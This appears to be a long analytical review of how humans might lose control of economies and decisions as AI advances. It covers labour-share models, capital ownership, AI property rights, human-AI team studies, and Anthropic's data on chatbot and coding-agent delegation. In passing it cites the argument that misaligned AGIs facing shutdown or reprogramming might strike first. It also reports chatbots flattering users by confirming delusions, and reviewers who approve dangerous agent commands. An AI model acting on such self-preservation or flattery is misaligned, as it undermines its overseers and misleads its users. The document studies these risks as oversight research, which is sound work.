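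One objection is that humans could own the economy without running it. In a 2025 interview with Rob Wiblin, David Duvenaud compared such owners to a "useless head of state" in charge of an economy they don't understand. They could lose their assets to fraud, new laws or a hostile government, or keep them while someone else's wealth grows faster. Duvenaud admits he has no decisive argument against the possibility that humans could collect a small rent forever.

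### When computers can do any job

The economist Pascual Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*, models an economy in which either a person or a computer can do any kind of work:

X = L + Q/α

For each kind of work, X is how much gets done, L is human labour, Q is the computing power assigned to it, and α is the computing power needed to replace one person. AGI makes α finite for every kind of work, though possibly very large. Replacing a therapist, for example, might take a huge amount of computing power to make up for the missing human touch.

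Restrepo separates bottleneck work, which has to expand for the economy to keep growing, from supplementary work, which doesn't. Producing energy is probably a bottleneck, while crafts and hospitality may not be. If only humans did a bottleneck job, its output would stay fixed and hold back the whole economy. So computers end up doing every bottleneck job, sometimes alongside people. Some supplementary work may stay entirely human, but it pays less than a computer would cost, or firms would automate it.

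If all work is a bottleneck, total output eventually becomes

Y = A(Q + H)

where Q is now all the computing power in the economy, H is the computing power it would take to replace every worker, and A is the output from one unit of computing power. Suppose A is 1, and Q and H are both 100. Output is 200 and workers get half of it. If Q then grows to 10,000, output rises to 10,100, but the workers still earn 100 between them, which is now 1% of the total.

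Restrepo proves that total wages would still be at least as high as before AGI, because workers could always set up a zone without AGI and produce what they used to. The proof assumes that labour and computing power are the only scarce resources. A zone that had to outbid data centres for land and energy might do worse, although Restrepo expects AGI to increase the supply of both. The result also applies only to workers as a group. If the software to automate a trade arrives suddenly and computing power is plentiful, wages in that trade drop as soon as its last task can be automated.

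Restrepo also considers AGI that does scientific research, and his equations imply that wages keep rising in that case. Suppose computing power grows by 20% a year, and new ideas get harder to find at a rate (β in the model) of 2. Technology and wages then grow by about 10% a year and output by about 30%, so workers' share of income halves about every four years even as they quickly get richer.

The title of Restrepo's paper, "We Won't Be Missed," refers to workers also losing their importance to the economy. If half of all workers stopped working today, the economy would collapse, but in an AGI economy nobody would miss them. Workers would have more money than they do now but almost no bargaining power. Nearly all income would go to whoever owned the computers, and the model does not determine who that is.

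### Who would own the machines?

Philip Trammell and Dwarkesh Patel, in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, argue that ownership would keep only a small and shrinking number of people influential. The economist Thomas Piketty claimed that inequality tends to grow because the rich save more and earn better returns. Trammell and Patel think he was wrong about the past, because capital has needed workers. A worker with two hands has little use for a third hammer, so when the rich accumulated more capital, its returns fell and wages rose. They cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which found that capital doesn't easily replace labour, at least in the United States.

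Robots would remove this correction because they can use the extra hammers. Wages might still be very high, but labour's share of income would approach zero and almost all income would go to owners of capital. The Gini coefficient measures inequality on a scale from 0, where everyone has the same amount, to 1, where one person has everything. For Americans it is 0.42 for income before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth. If everyone's wealth earned the same rate of return and wages stopped mattering, income inequality would rise to about 0.75. The highest national figure on record for income is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

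The real figure would probably be even higher, because poorer Americans mostly own houses, which don't help run an automated economy. The wealthiest 1% own 54% of the shares held by American households, and the bottom half own 1%. Many of the most promising AI companies don't sell shares to the public.

Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* describes an argument that inequality might stop growing at that point, because AI would give everyone roughly equal investment advice and so everyone would earn the same return. Trammell and Patel doubt that returns would be equal, partly because large investors can get into deals that small ones can't. Even with equal returns, inequality could keep growing because people save different amounts. Suppose two families start with the same wealth and both earn 20% a year. If one reinvests 90% of its earnings and the other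 reinvests half, the first will be about 33 times richer after 50 years.

Trammell and Patel also expect poor countries to stop catching up with rich ones. Until now, poor countries could grow quickly by importing equipment for their underused workers, but that doesn't help if the equipment doesn't need workers. So humanity could still own everything while most people, and most countries, own very little of it.

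### Labour's share of income so far

Labour's share of income is already at a record low in the United States. Employee pay and benefits were 49.6% of gross domestic income in the third quarter of 2026, according to Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026), which puts 2026 on track to be the only year since 1929 in which workers got less than half. The Bureau of Labor Statistics, which measures pay as a share of business output outside farming, reported 53.0% for the same quarter, the lowest since its series began in 1947. These figures are less precise than they look. In August, GDN Online reported that the bureau had put the second quarter at 52.9%, an estimate it must have since raised for 53.0% to be a record low.

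AI is unlikely to explain most of this. The labour share has been falling for decades, which GDN Online attributes to forces such as weaker unions and globalisation. In *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* (2026), Axios describes the share as an indicator of bargaining power, which workers have been losing since they briefly had an advantage during the pandemic. The recent fall would look the same in the data whether machines had started to replace workers or employers had simply become better at holding down pay.

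Even a sharper fall in the labour share wouldn't show that people were losing control, because it measures only how income is divided between work and ownership. If every citizen of a country owned an equal part of all its robots, the citizens could be very powerful even with a labour share of zero. More useful measures would be how many people own a significant amount of computing power and how often shareholders overrule the AI that runs their company.

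### Landlords in an industrial revolution

Humans might not keep their share of wealth even if they started with all the capital. In *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment*, Beren Millidge (2024) compares them to the landed aristocrats who owned most of Europe's capital and controlled its politics before the Industrial Revolution. Within a century or two, the aristocrats had become a minor force at best. The new fortunes came from factories and railways, and aristocrats who understood farming couldn't tell how much a factory would earn on a given site. Investing a little in everything would also have been difficult, because much of the growth came from new firms, many of which needed little outside money.

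Commenters on a forum version of *Capital ownership will not prevent human disempowerment* disagreed about how badly the aristocrats had done. One said that the heirs of European nobles are still very rich on average. Another replied that this counts only the families that kept their titles and money. Nobles were about 2% of Europe's population in the 18th century. If even 0.1% of people in Britain still lived off inherited land, there would be about 68,000 of them, far more than the commenter thought there are. Both commenters could be right, and neither claimed that the heirs still run the country.

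Millidge also argues more generally that if newcomers capture even 1% of the value in each round of growth, the original owners' share shrinks geometrically. That is true, but at 1% it shrinks very slowly. Suppose each round doubles the economy, and humans lose 1% of the returns on their capital to AIs that keep all of their own returns. The human share would take 138 doublings to halve, by which time the economy would be more than 10⁴¹ times larger. If humans lost half of their returns, it would take fewer than three doublings. Millidge thinks incumbents have usually captured less than half of new value, so the argument depends on owners in the AI era doing about as badly.

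There is good reason to think human owners would do better than the aristocrats did if alignment is solved. The industrialists were working for themselves. One commenter pointed out that if the aristocrats had had the equivalent of strong alignment, with no loss of competitiveness, those who owned a given share of the capital would have had the same share of industrialists and workers devoted to enriching them. They could then have asked a loyal industrialist where to build a factory. Loyal AI would also help with Millidge's worry that managers hold most of the practical power because they know far more than shareholders.

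Millidge is mainly concerned with AIs that own property and act independently of people. He sees little direct economic incentive to build them, and thinks they are more likely to come from mistakes, hostile humans or a gradual increase in autonomy, which is close to the argument from competition. If every AI has a human principal, humans as a group would still own everything, because whatever one person loses to fraud or bad investments, another person gains.

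### Capital that nobody supervises

Suppose humans supervise 99% of all capital, and it grows by 10% a year. The other 1% runs without supervision and grows by 15%. After t years, the supervised share is

99 × 1.10ᵗ / (99 × 1.10ᵗ + 1.15ᵗ)

The supervised share is about 91% after 50 years, 54% after 100 and 11% after 150. If the growth rates are 50% and 100% instead, it falls to half in 16 years. Supervised capital still grows as it loses share. When its share reaches half, it is about 19,000 times its original size in the slow case and over 600 times in the fast one.

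The two sides disagree about the calculation's assumptions that no human owns the unsupervised capital and that nobody taxes it. If humans own it, they still have 100% of the wealth after 150 years, though they supervise only 11% of it. If a government takes a third of the returns on unsupervised capital each year, that capital grows by 10% a year, the same rate as supervised capital, and the supervised share stays at 99% forever.

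Spending, like supervision, can cause the gap in growth, because owners who spend more accumulate wealth more slowly. Trammell and Patel expect trusts and foundations to hold a growing share of wealth, since their founders can stop anyone from spending it quickly. American foundations generally have to spend at least 5% of their assets a year, but returns in an automated economy could be many times that. If all capital earns 20% a year, families that spend half of what they earn grow their wealth by 10% a year, while a foundation that spends only the minimum grows by 15%.

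An aligned AI could run such a foundation according to the instructions of someone who died a century ago. A growing part of the economy would then have no living person directing it, even though no AI owned anything or disobeyed anyone. I think capital is more likely to escape human control this way, if alignment is solved, than through robots that accumulate wealth for themselves. It is also easier to prevent, because legislators can limit how long a trust lasts or require it to spend a minimum amount.

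### Taxes and public ownership

Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, picks out two claims in Trammell and Patel's essay, that labour's share of income will go to zero and that a progressive global tax on capital would then be essentially the only way to prevent extreme inequality. Solving alignment would not determine the rate of such a tax or who gets the money.

In some ways the tax should be easier to justify than today's taxes, because a government would no longer have to let people keep most of their income to encourage hard work. But it would slow growth, and the capital could leave. Suppose an investor has equal amounts in two countries, and when one raises its taxes, the investor puts all new investment in the other. Trammell and Patel note that the lower-tax country would have twice as much of the investor's capital after around a decade with 5% returns, but in less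 than a year with 100% returns. Robot factories also don't need skilled workers nearby, so they can be built almost anywhere. A tax haven might even outgrow the countries trying to punish it.

Land can't be moved abroad to avoid a tax, but natural resources earn only about 5% of global income, and a tax on them can't raise more than they earn. Governments could instead own the capital themselves. Restrepo suggests treating computing power as a public resource and sharing its returns. Trammell and Patel point out that state ownership wouldn't require central planning, since AI entrepreneurs could still compete. State ownership would stop private fortunes from growing unchecked, but everyone's income would then depend on who controlled the state.

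### Should AIs own property?

Under current law, AIs are the property of the companies that make them. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein propose letting AGIs make contracts, own property and sue. They are mainly concerned with misaligned AGIs, which have a reason to attack first if they expect their owners to switch them off or reprogram them. Trade would give both sides something to lose from conflict. Salib and Goldstein think humans could keep selling some kinds of work for a long time, because AIs' time might be too valuable to spend on it. In Restrepo's model, humans could also keep selling work, but their sales would make up a shrinking share of the economy.

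Guive Assadi argues in *The case for AI property rights* that property rights would protect humans even if their labour were worthless. The other 49 American states could confiscate Alaska's roughly $1 trillion of wealth, but all other owners would then wonder whether they were next. AIs with property of their own would have the same reason to leave humans' property alone. He accepts that this protection fails if one AI becomes far more powerful than everyone else, if AIs coordinate almost perfectly, or if they settle on a rule that only AIs can own things.

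Assadi's historical cases fit this fairly well. The British let some Indian royal houses keep their lands until 1948, but colonists in Tasmania, who were far more powerful than the inhabitants and shared no legal system with them, took everything. He therefore expects humans to be safer if AIs join the economy gradually. At the start of 2026 he gave only a 5–10% chance that AI would rapidly improve itself through software alone. That estimate seems less plausible now that AI is speeding up its own development.

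Duvenaud worries about a later stage, when the economy has grown so much that land or energy is scarce again. A family living on an acre might be using resources that could run millions of digital minds, and a government might come to see that as indecent. The family's hold on its acre would depend on whether anyone powerful still had a reason to respect old property claims.

Alignment could weaken one reason not to confiscate property, which is that production may fall. Assadi's main example is Russia after 1918, where production collapsed once the Bolsheviks had seized industry and crops. People stop working and investing if they expect to lose the proceeds, but intent-aligned AIs would keep working for whoever had seized the factories. AIs with property and goals of their own might object, which would make human owners safer. But AIs would then own some of the wealth, and their share could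 outgrow everything humans own unless governments taxed it.

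## Experiments on people working with more capable AI

An owner who has the right to overrule a more capable AI may get worse results by doing so, because many of the owner's corrections will be mistakes. Experimenters can test this by comparing the AI working alone with the same AI working under a person who can overrule it. They can also study when people choose to hand over control, and whether they can still do the work if the AI is no longer available.

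### Chess players and their programs

Chess players have worked with stronger machines for longer than almost anyone else. In 1998, Garry Kasparov introduced "advanced chess", in which a player consults a program during the game. Between 2005 and 2008, eight "freestyle" tournaments admitted people, programs, and "centaurs", which were teams of both in which the human made the final decision on each move. The programs already played better than any human, but *Modeling the Centaur* (Shoresh and Loewenstein, 2025) reports that a centaur team consistently came first.

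It is less clear that centaur teams played better chess in general. *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone* compares 850 performances from these tournaments with a similar number by programs alone, using a later and stronger program to evaluate the moves. Ranked by how often their moves matched the stronger program's choice, freestyle entrants took 85 of the top 100 places, but their average error was slightly larger than that of the programs playing alone.

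The people who did well with chess programs weren't necessarily good at chess. Krakowski, Luger and Raisch (2023) followed 112 players through conventional tournaments, centaur tournaments, in which people play with a program's help, and engine tournaments, in which people choose and tune a program but don't play. In conventional games, a player whose Elo rating (a measure of strength based on past results) was one standard deviation, or 183 points, higher was about 22 percentage points more likely to win. In centaur games, the same advantage made almost no difference. Skill at working with programs, which the researchers estimated from earlier centaur results, did help. A player one standard deviation better at this was 7.6 percentage points more likely to win a centaur game. A similar skill seemed to help people avoid losing engine games, but the analysis included only 122 of those games.

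So people had mostly stopped contributing good moves, but for a while they could still help by managing the programs that found them. According to Marginal Revolution's *“Centaur chess” is now run by computers* (2024), the human in a centaur team mainly decided which program to trust when two disagreed. Programs then became so strong that choosing between them was pointless for some years. Choosing became useful again once there were strong programs that worked on different principles, but by then another program was making the choice.

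In correspondence chess, players can use chess programs freely and spend days or weeks on a move. The Spectator's *Lengthy Correspondence* (2022) describes a world championship in which 120 games produced one ordinary win. The champion, Jon Edwards, spent thousands of hours trying to win one particular game and failed. One of his two victories apparently came from an opponent's clerical error in registering a move. These results leave very little room for players to improve on the programs, but they don't prove that the players added nothing, because good play on both sides probably leads to a draw anyway, and someone can improve a position without changing the result.

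Shoresh and Loewenstein tried to measure how much a weaker partner could contribute in principle. In place of a person, they used Maia, a chess program that imitates human players, and paired it with Leela, which learned only by playing against itself. When the two disagreed about a move, a "manager" chose between them. Each team played 1,000 games against a third program, scoring one point for a win and half a point for a draw.

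When the partners were about equally strong, Maia scored 40% alone and Leela 35%. With an expert chess program as manager, the team scored 48%. A much stronger expert raised the team's score only to about 50%, although that expert would have scored 94% if it had played the games itself. This is probably because the expert judged each move as if it, rather than the weaker partners, would play the rest of the game. A manager trained only to learn which partner did better in which positions reached 54%.

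The researchers then paired Maia with stronger versions of Leela. Both managers still played better than Leela alone when the gap in strength was smallest, but neither did at the two larger gaps. An "oracle" that could simulate how both partners and the opponent would reply still found a lot of room for improvement, though it chose Maia's move only occasionally. A much weaker partner may therefore make a few very valuable suggestions, but nobody has a good way to identify them without the oracle's unfair advantages.

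All of these players wanted to win, and the rules defined winning for them, but a person in charge of an AGI would also have to decide what to aim for. Even in chess, someone may reasonably prefer a reckless, beautiful game to a safe draw, though every program would mark the moves as errors. Ciancarini and Pareschi (2026), in *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?*, similarly separate choosing moves from setting objectives. They argue that once a machine is far ahead, a person who intervenes in single moves has many chances to make them worse and few to make them better, but may still be useful for setting objectives or handling exceptions. The chess record is good evidence that intervening in single moves rarely helps, but it hardly tests whether people would still be useful in those other roles, because the objective in chess never changes.

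### People and AI on other tasks

Ciancarini and Pareschi found 28 recent chess studies that used language models, and none of them directly tested whether a person and a model do better together than either does alone. Researchers have tested this on many other tasks. Ciancarini and Pareschi define two measures, where P is performance, H is the human and A is the AI:

augmentation = P(H + A) − P(H)

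synergy = P(H + A) − max{P(H), P(A)}

*From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026) reports a case in which people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI alone 73%, and the two together 69%. People were 14 points more accurate with the AI than without it (augmentation), so they had good reason to want it. But the two together were 4 points less accurate than the AI alone (a synergy of −4), so anyone who cared only about accuracy should have used the AI by itself.

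A 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments by Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone found that people with AI did better than people alone (Hedges' g = 0.64) but worse than the human or AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23). Hedges' g is roughly the gap between two averages in standard deviations. According to *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), combinations beat the better partner by 0.46 when that was the human, and fell short of it by 0.54 when it was the AI.

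*Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the loss disappeared when the analysis included only studies from 2022 and 2023, which gave some reason to hope that newer systems would do better. The update by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, makes this look less likely. It covers only generative AI and has almost no studies in common with the original. Across 420 papers, people with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53). If scores follow a bell curve, this means the average person with AI does better than about 70% of people without it. But the combinations still did worse than the better partner alone (g = −0.35, 95% confidence interval −0.52 to −0.18).

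The second result is less certain than the first. Only 54 experiments tested the AI alone, compared with 451 that could be used to measure augmentation, and the loss shrinks to 0.20 without the outliers. Results also varied greatly between experiments. AI agents did nearly all the work of finding papers and extracting numbers, and humans checked only a small part of it. Still, two analyses of almost entirely different studies found an effect in the same direction.

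Vaccaro and colleagues also found better results when people and AI divided the work, for instance by taking different subtasks. Dividing the work may itself improve results, or people may divide work mostly on tasks that are easy to divide.

Some of the best trials are in medicine. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews a Swedish trial of breast cancer screening with 105,934 women. Radiologists with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under the standard practice of two readings per scan. Their reading workload was 44% lower, and cancers turned up between screenings no more often than under standard practice. But the trial had no group in which the AI worked alone, so we can't tell from it how much the radiologists contributed.

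A smaller trial did make that comparison. Doctors diagnosed written cases either with or without access to GPT-4, an older language model. They scored 76% with it and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. In a radiology study cited in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, AI predictions didn't improve average performance either, because radiologists gave them too little weight.

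These experiments suggest that people who can overrule a better AI often lose some of its advantage. There isn't much reason to expect this to improve with AGI, which would be further ahead of them on more tasks. But average accuracy is a poor measure of an overseer's value, because it can miss the benefit of preventing a rare, costly mistake. Suppose a reviewer loses an average of $1 on each of 10,000 AI decisions but also stops one mistake that would have cost $50,000. The reviewer saves $40,000 overall, but in almost any short experiment would appear only to make the AI's decisions worse.

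This defence only works if reviewers catch big mistakes, and they often seem to miss them. Sánchez describes experiments in which readers of medical images became much less accurate when the AI was wrong, and another in which bad advice misled even doctors trained in how AI works. So people can ignore good advice and follow bad advice, sometimes in the same profession. If alignment is solved, bad advice should be rarer, but people will also have fewer chances to learn to recognise it.

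None of these tasks required people to say what they wanted. The doctors weren't deciding how much a year of life is worth, or whether a patient should accept a painful treatment to gain one. Someone who doesn't make a diagnosis more accurate can still be the right person to make that choice.

### When people hand over control

In most of these experiments, the researchers decided who was in charge of what. Nargund, Caetano and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Mode Switching in Human-AI Collaboration*, let people decide for themselves in a game called hand-and-brain chess. The "brain" names a type of piece, and the "hand" chooses a move with a piece of that type. The player took one role and the AI took the other. Unlike the human in the Queen's Dilemma, the player could switch roles on any of their turns.

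Eight members of a chess club, rated from 400 to 2200, partnered with Maia, which had a fixed rating of 1500. The researchers excluded opening moves and positions already won or lost, which left 381 choices, split almost evenly between the roles. Players switched roles in 133 of them, or about 35%.

They switched slightly more often in positions where a lot depended on the next move, and their moves after a switch were worse by about a tenth of a pawn on average. These results are only suggestive. People may play worse in difficult positions whether or not they switch, so switching may not have caused the mistakes. The statistical tests also treated turns as independent observations, although they all came from the same eight people.

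In interviews, players said they often chose to be the hand when they had many options or didn't know what to do, because the AI then narrowed the options for them. They chose to be the brain, and so kept the broader decision, when they had a definite aim, such as protecting a valuable piece or avoiding a blunder. The directors of the AI-run company are in much the same position as the hand, because they pick from a short list and still feel that they are deciding.

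If people generally behave like this, they will hand over more of the broad decisions as the world becomes harder to understand. Each handover could be sensible, but people would keep control only of what they already understood, which might be a shrinking part of what matters.

People were also poor at predicting their own choices. Before playing, seven of the eight said they would rather be the brain if their partner was about equally skilled. Nargund and colleagues found that only three players' behaviour matched their stated preferences. Trust in the AI seemed to depend partly on the result. Players who won gave it an average trust score of 3.5 out of 6, while those who drew gave it 1.8, though the program and its strength were the same. Some players took its surprising moves as signs of deeper insight, and others found them infuriating.

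Maia was weaker than some of the players, so the experiment didn't test superhuman AI, and those players were right not to trust it blindly. Players also couldn't take full control or give it up entirely, since every move needed both partners. An aligned AGI would have a far better record than Maia and, unlike Maia, could explain itself when the people it works for asked. Both differences would probably lead people to hand over more control. A game that lasts a few minutes can't show whether they would later want control back, or would still know how to use it.

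### Losing the skill to take over

The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* argues, much like Sahoo, that when AI takes over work, the people overseeing it lose the practice they need to oversee it well. A lawyer who spends two years reviewing contracts drafted by AI may gradually lose the ability to notice what a contract is missing. The argument is plausible, but most of its evidence is about how fast AI is improving and how readily people trust automation, not whether anyone has lost a skill.

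Colonoscopy provides a more direct test. A doctor examines the bowel with a camera, and an AI can mark possible growths on the screen. Sánchez reports a 2025 Polish study of 19 doctors and 1,443 examinations done without AI, some before the clinics introduced it and some after the doctors had got used to it. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of patients before and 22.4% after.

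If AI caused that drop, doctors missed growths they would previously have found in about six of every hundred patients. But the study had no comparison group of doctors who never used AI, so changes in patients or workload could explain some of the drop. Sánchez treats the result as a signal that needs further testing.

A Norwegian trial has since found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They counted the examinations that found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more:

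| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less experienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. The gain that seemed to remain afterwards came mostly from a change in who did the examinations. The three less experienced doctors with the lowest detection rates at the start did 25 or fewer examinations each in the last phase, and the remaining gain almost disappeared once the researchers accounted for differences between doctors. Pedersen and colleagues had expected a lasting improvement, so the result went against optimistic predictions as well as pessimistic ones.

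The two studies are more compatible than they seem. The Norwegian results for experienced doctors are roughly consistent with anything from a fall to 23% to a rise to 31%. The Norwegians also counted only larger growths, whereas in an earlier trial that Sánchez describes, AI mostly helped doctors find small ones. Doctors might lose the habit of looking for small growths and still notice large ones. On current evidence, a few months of working with AI might weaken a skill, but not necessarily.

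These studies are most relevant to whether people could do without an AI they had switched off. But the Norwegian doctors had all done at least 100 colonoscopies before the trial. After AGI, many people might never learn the work, and a study of trained doctors can't show how well those people would manage. Neither study tested whether doctors could spot an AI's mistakes, which is a different skill from finding growths on their own.

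AI can also teach people things that no human knew. Ciancarini and Pareschi describe a 2025 experiment in which Schut and colleagues extracted concepts new to human chess from AlphaZero, a superhuman chess program. Four elite grandmasters studied examples of these concepts and then got better at applying them. The sample was tiny and very unusual, and the researchers had deliberately left out concepts that looked too hard to teach.

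An aligned AGI would presumably be a much better teacher than AlphaZero, which wasn't designed to teach, so how much skill people lose is partly their choice. The World Economic Forum's article recommends regular practice without AI, as pilots do when they fly without the autopilot. This takes time, and a company whose rivals skip the practice will be tempted to skip it too. Practice can keep a doctor good at finding polyps, but it becomes less useful as the work moves further beyond what an unaided person could do, and it can't prepare anyone to take over work that no human has ever been able to do.

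### Faithful agents on opposite sides

Sourbut and colleagues showed in theory that agents can serve their own principals faithfully and still leave all of them worse off. Chess tests a small part of this, because each player's program plays only to win for its owner. As players rely more on programs, they find it harder to beat each other. Krakowski and colleagues found that 39% of conventional games ended in draws, compared with 54% of centaur games and 77% of engine games. *Not all draws are the same* (Nickel, 2025) reports that around 98% of games in many correspondence chess tournaments are now drawn.

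The correspondence world championship that ended in August 2025 is an extreme case. *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner* (Tani, 2025) records 126 draws and ten wins, and all ten wins occurred because one player, a former world champion, died suddenly. Ten people shared the title.

This mildly supports the strategy-stealing assumption, since people with equally good programs can at least avoid losing to each other. But chess players start with equal pieces, take turns, and can't threaten each other outside the game. A country with weaker AI and fewer factories than its rival might not be able to avoid defeat.

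Chess can't show whether faithful agents would cooperate, because one side's gain is always the other's loss. A better test would use a shared resource, such as a fishery that collapses if everyone takes too much. Each agent would get private instructions from a different person, and the experimenters would compare the agents' catch with what the same people caught when they negotiated for themselves.

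The experimenters would also have to check that the agents were loyal. An agent that gives away its principal's fish because it agrees too readily would look cooperative, but it would be failing the person it works for. If the experimenters kept loyalty fixed and made the agents more capable, they could begin to answer Duvenaud's question about whether cooperation gets easier as everyone gets smarter. A good result would still be weak evidence about governments with AGI, because the agents in a fishery experiment have to accept its rules, while governments can change the rules or go to war over them.

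## How much people and organisations already hand over to AI

Outside of experiments, people choose how much to hand over to AI. Most of the detailed records of these choices come from one company, Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude and earns more when people delegate more to it.

### Asking a chatbot what to do

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, January 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude's consumer chatbot from 12 to 19 December 2025. Two of the four researchers, Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, had also worked on the gradual disempowerment paper with Kulveit.

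They call someone situationally disempowered to the extent that the person has inaccurate beliefs about reality, makes value judgments that aren't authentically their own, or acts in ways that don't fit their values. Suppose someone is deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. An AI could convince them that the forest is only scrubland, pressure them into putting the economy ahead of wildlife when that isn't their own view, or draft a public comment for them that misstates their position. The definition is about how well people understand and act within their circumstances, so even a prisoner can be empowered in this sense.

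The researchers couldn't observe people's values, or what people did after they closed the chat. So they mostly measured a conversation's potential to disempower someone, and separately looked for signs that it had done so, such as a user returning to express regret.

| What the AI could distort | Example of severe potential | Conversations with signs that it happened |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | The AI confirms a user's delusion about a government plot | 0.048% |
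| Value judgments | The user trusts only the AI's ethical guidance | None found |
| Actions | The user leaves many decisions to the AI, in several parts of life | 0.018% |

AI did nearly all of the classification, to protect users' privacy. A small Claude model first removed conversations that were clearly irrelevant, such as purely technical ones, and conversations with malicious users. A larger model then rated each remaining conversation as none, mild, moderate or severe for each kind of distortion. It also rated four things that might make distortion more likely: treating the AI as an authority, emotional attachment to it, dependence on it, and personal vulnerability. In a comparison with human ratings, over 95% of its ratings were within one level. This is a loose measure of agreement, because the scale has only four levels and "mild" counts as agreeing with "moderate".

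Even the most common kind of severe potential, the potential to distort beliefs, appeared in only 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At that rate, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such conversations daily. About one in 300 conversations involved a severely vulnerable user.

About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, compared with about 5% for both society and culture and health, and less than 1% for software development, which made up around 40% of all use.

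The AI rarely invented falsehoods, and more often agreed with what users already suspected, for instance that relatives and intelligence agencies were stalking them. Other users asked what to text someone they were attracted to, and sent the AI's wording more or less unchanged. Some regretted it immediately, and told the AI things like "it wasn't me". Users had usually asked for these judgements and messages, and rarely argued with them.

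Solving alignment would probably help with some of these cases much more than others. An AI that confirms a delusion is flattering its user, and an intent-aligned AI would presumably try to avoid that. But an AI that writes a breakup message on request has done what its user asked. If aligned AI writes better messages, people may ask for more of them.

### What users like, and whether it is getting worse

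Sharma and colleagues examined over 500,000 interactions that users had rated thumbs up or thumbs down. For all three kinds of distortion, conversations with moderate or severe potential got a larger share of thumbs up than average. Ratings were also above average when users had apparently adopted a false belief and acted on it, but well below average when they had acted against their own values, probably because these users were more likely to notice. So user ratings are least useful as a warning when someone has been misled and doesn't know it.

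This looks a lot like Oberman's adviser, which gains approval by making people dependent. But the researchers also tested a preference model, which developers use in training to predict which answers people will like. On 360 artificial prompts designed to invite disempowering answers, choosing the answers the model scored highest did not much change how common disempowering answers were. Current training may therefore do little to prevent the problem, but it doesn't seem to strongly encourage it.

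Moderate and severe potential for disempowerment became more common in the rated conversations between late 2024 and late 2025, with a sharp rise around June 2025, but stayed below 10%. The rise began at about the time Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4. A shift towards personal subjects can't fully explain it, because the rates also rose within those subjects. But people may have become more comfortable telling a chatbot about their problems, or the people who leave ratings may have changed. If models make fewer plain mistakes, fewer people will complain about mistakes, and emotional conversations will make up a larger share of the conversations that get rated. Signs of actual disempowerment fell again towards the end of the period, so the trend is fairly weak evidence that people are handing over more to AI.

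The study also covers only one company's chatbot, and it treats each conversation separately, so it would miss a user who regretted the AI's advice and never mentioned it. Sharma and colleagues therefore think their figures for actual disempowerment are probably too low.

The definition also leaves out much of what this question is about. Someone who can no longer navigate by the stars, but has GPS, doesn't count as disempowered, and neither does someone who merely defers to an AI. The directors of the AI-run company might not count either, since the AI's summaries are honest and its recommendations fit what they value, yet they have lost effective control of the firm. Low rates of situational disempowerment are reassuring about deception and flattery, but they give little reassurance about this kind of loss of control.

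Sharma and colleagues connect their results to gradual disempowerment through competition. They expect people to face competition from teams of people and AI before they face it from autonomous AI. If these teams outperform people who work alone, but their work systematically reflects values that their human members don't hold, important work would drift away from human values even though humans still had the jobs. For example, columnists who let an AI choose their arguments might write three times as much as those who don't, and gradually take over the opinion pages.

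The mechanism is plausible, but the study gives it only limited support. Of the subjects in the data, software is probably the one where competition at work matters most, yet it had one of the lowest rates. The higher rate for society and culture fits the argument better. The study also didn't measure whether teams that rely on AI in this way do better than those that don't.

### Approving what a coding agent does

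A coding agent is an AI that edits files and runs commands on a programmer's computer. Until August 2026, Anthropic's agent, Claude Code, asked for permission before each action by default, which gave users formal control over every step. They approved 97% of the requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

Because most of the commands were probably safe, that figure alone doesn't show that users were careless. So Anthropic had 1,053 paid professional testers work with the agent on a coding task, and in each session replaced one permission request with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. They refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more requests. An automated AI checker blocked 89% of the same commands, and the testers caught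 only six that it missed.

The testers weren't working on their own projects and might have been more careful if a mistake could have deleted something they cared about. Anthropic also used the results to justify a change to its product. But low stakes can't easily explain why the testers got worse as they went on, since the stakes were just as low at the start. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this decline "approval fatigue".

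Many users had already stopped reviewing commands. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off, and 62% of users had at some point either used that setting or told the agent not to ask again about a type of command. In August, Anthropic made the automated checker the default for most individual and team plans. By the company's figures, this made the agent safer, so users lost very little by giving up a right of review they hardly used.

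The same users rejected 39% of the plans the agent showed them before it started work. Many of these rejections may have been requests to change part of a plan, which is still a way of steering. People seem to keep much more effective control over what the agent sets out to do than over how it does it, and requiring human approval for every step could draw their attention away from the plan.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people hand over more as they gain experience. New users let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% among users who had reached 750 sessions. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (single stretches of work by the agent) compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic thinks experienced users have switched from checking each action in advance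 to watching and stepping in when something goes wrong. That seems reasonable, but they may also interrupt more because an agent that stops less often for approval does more work that can be interrupted.

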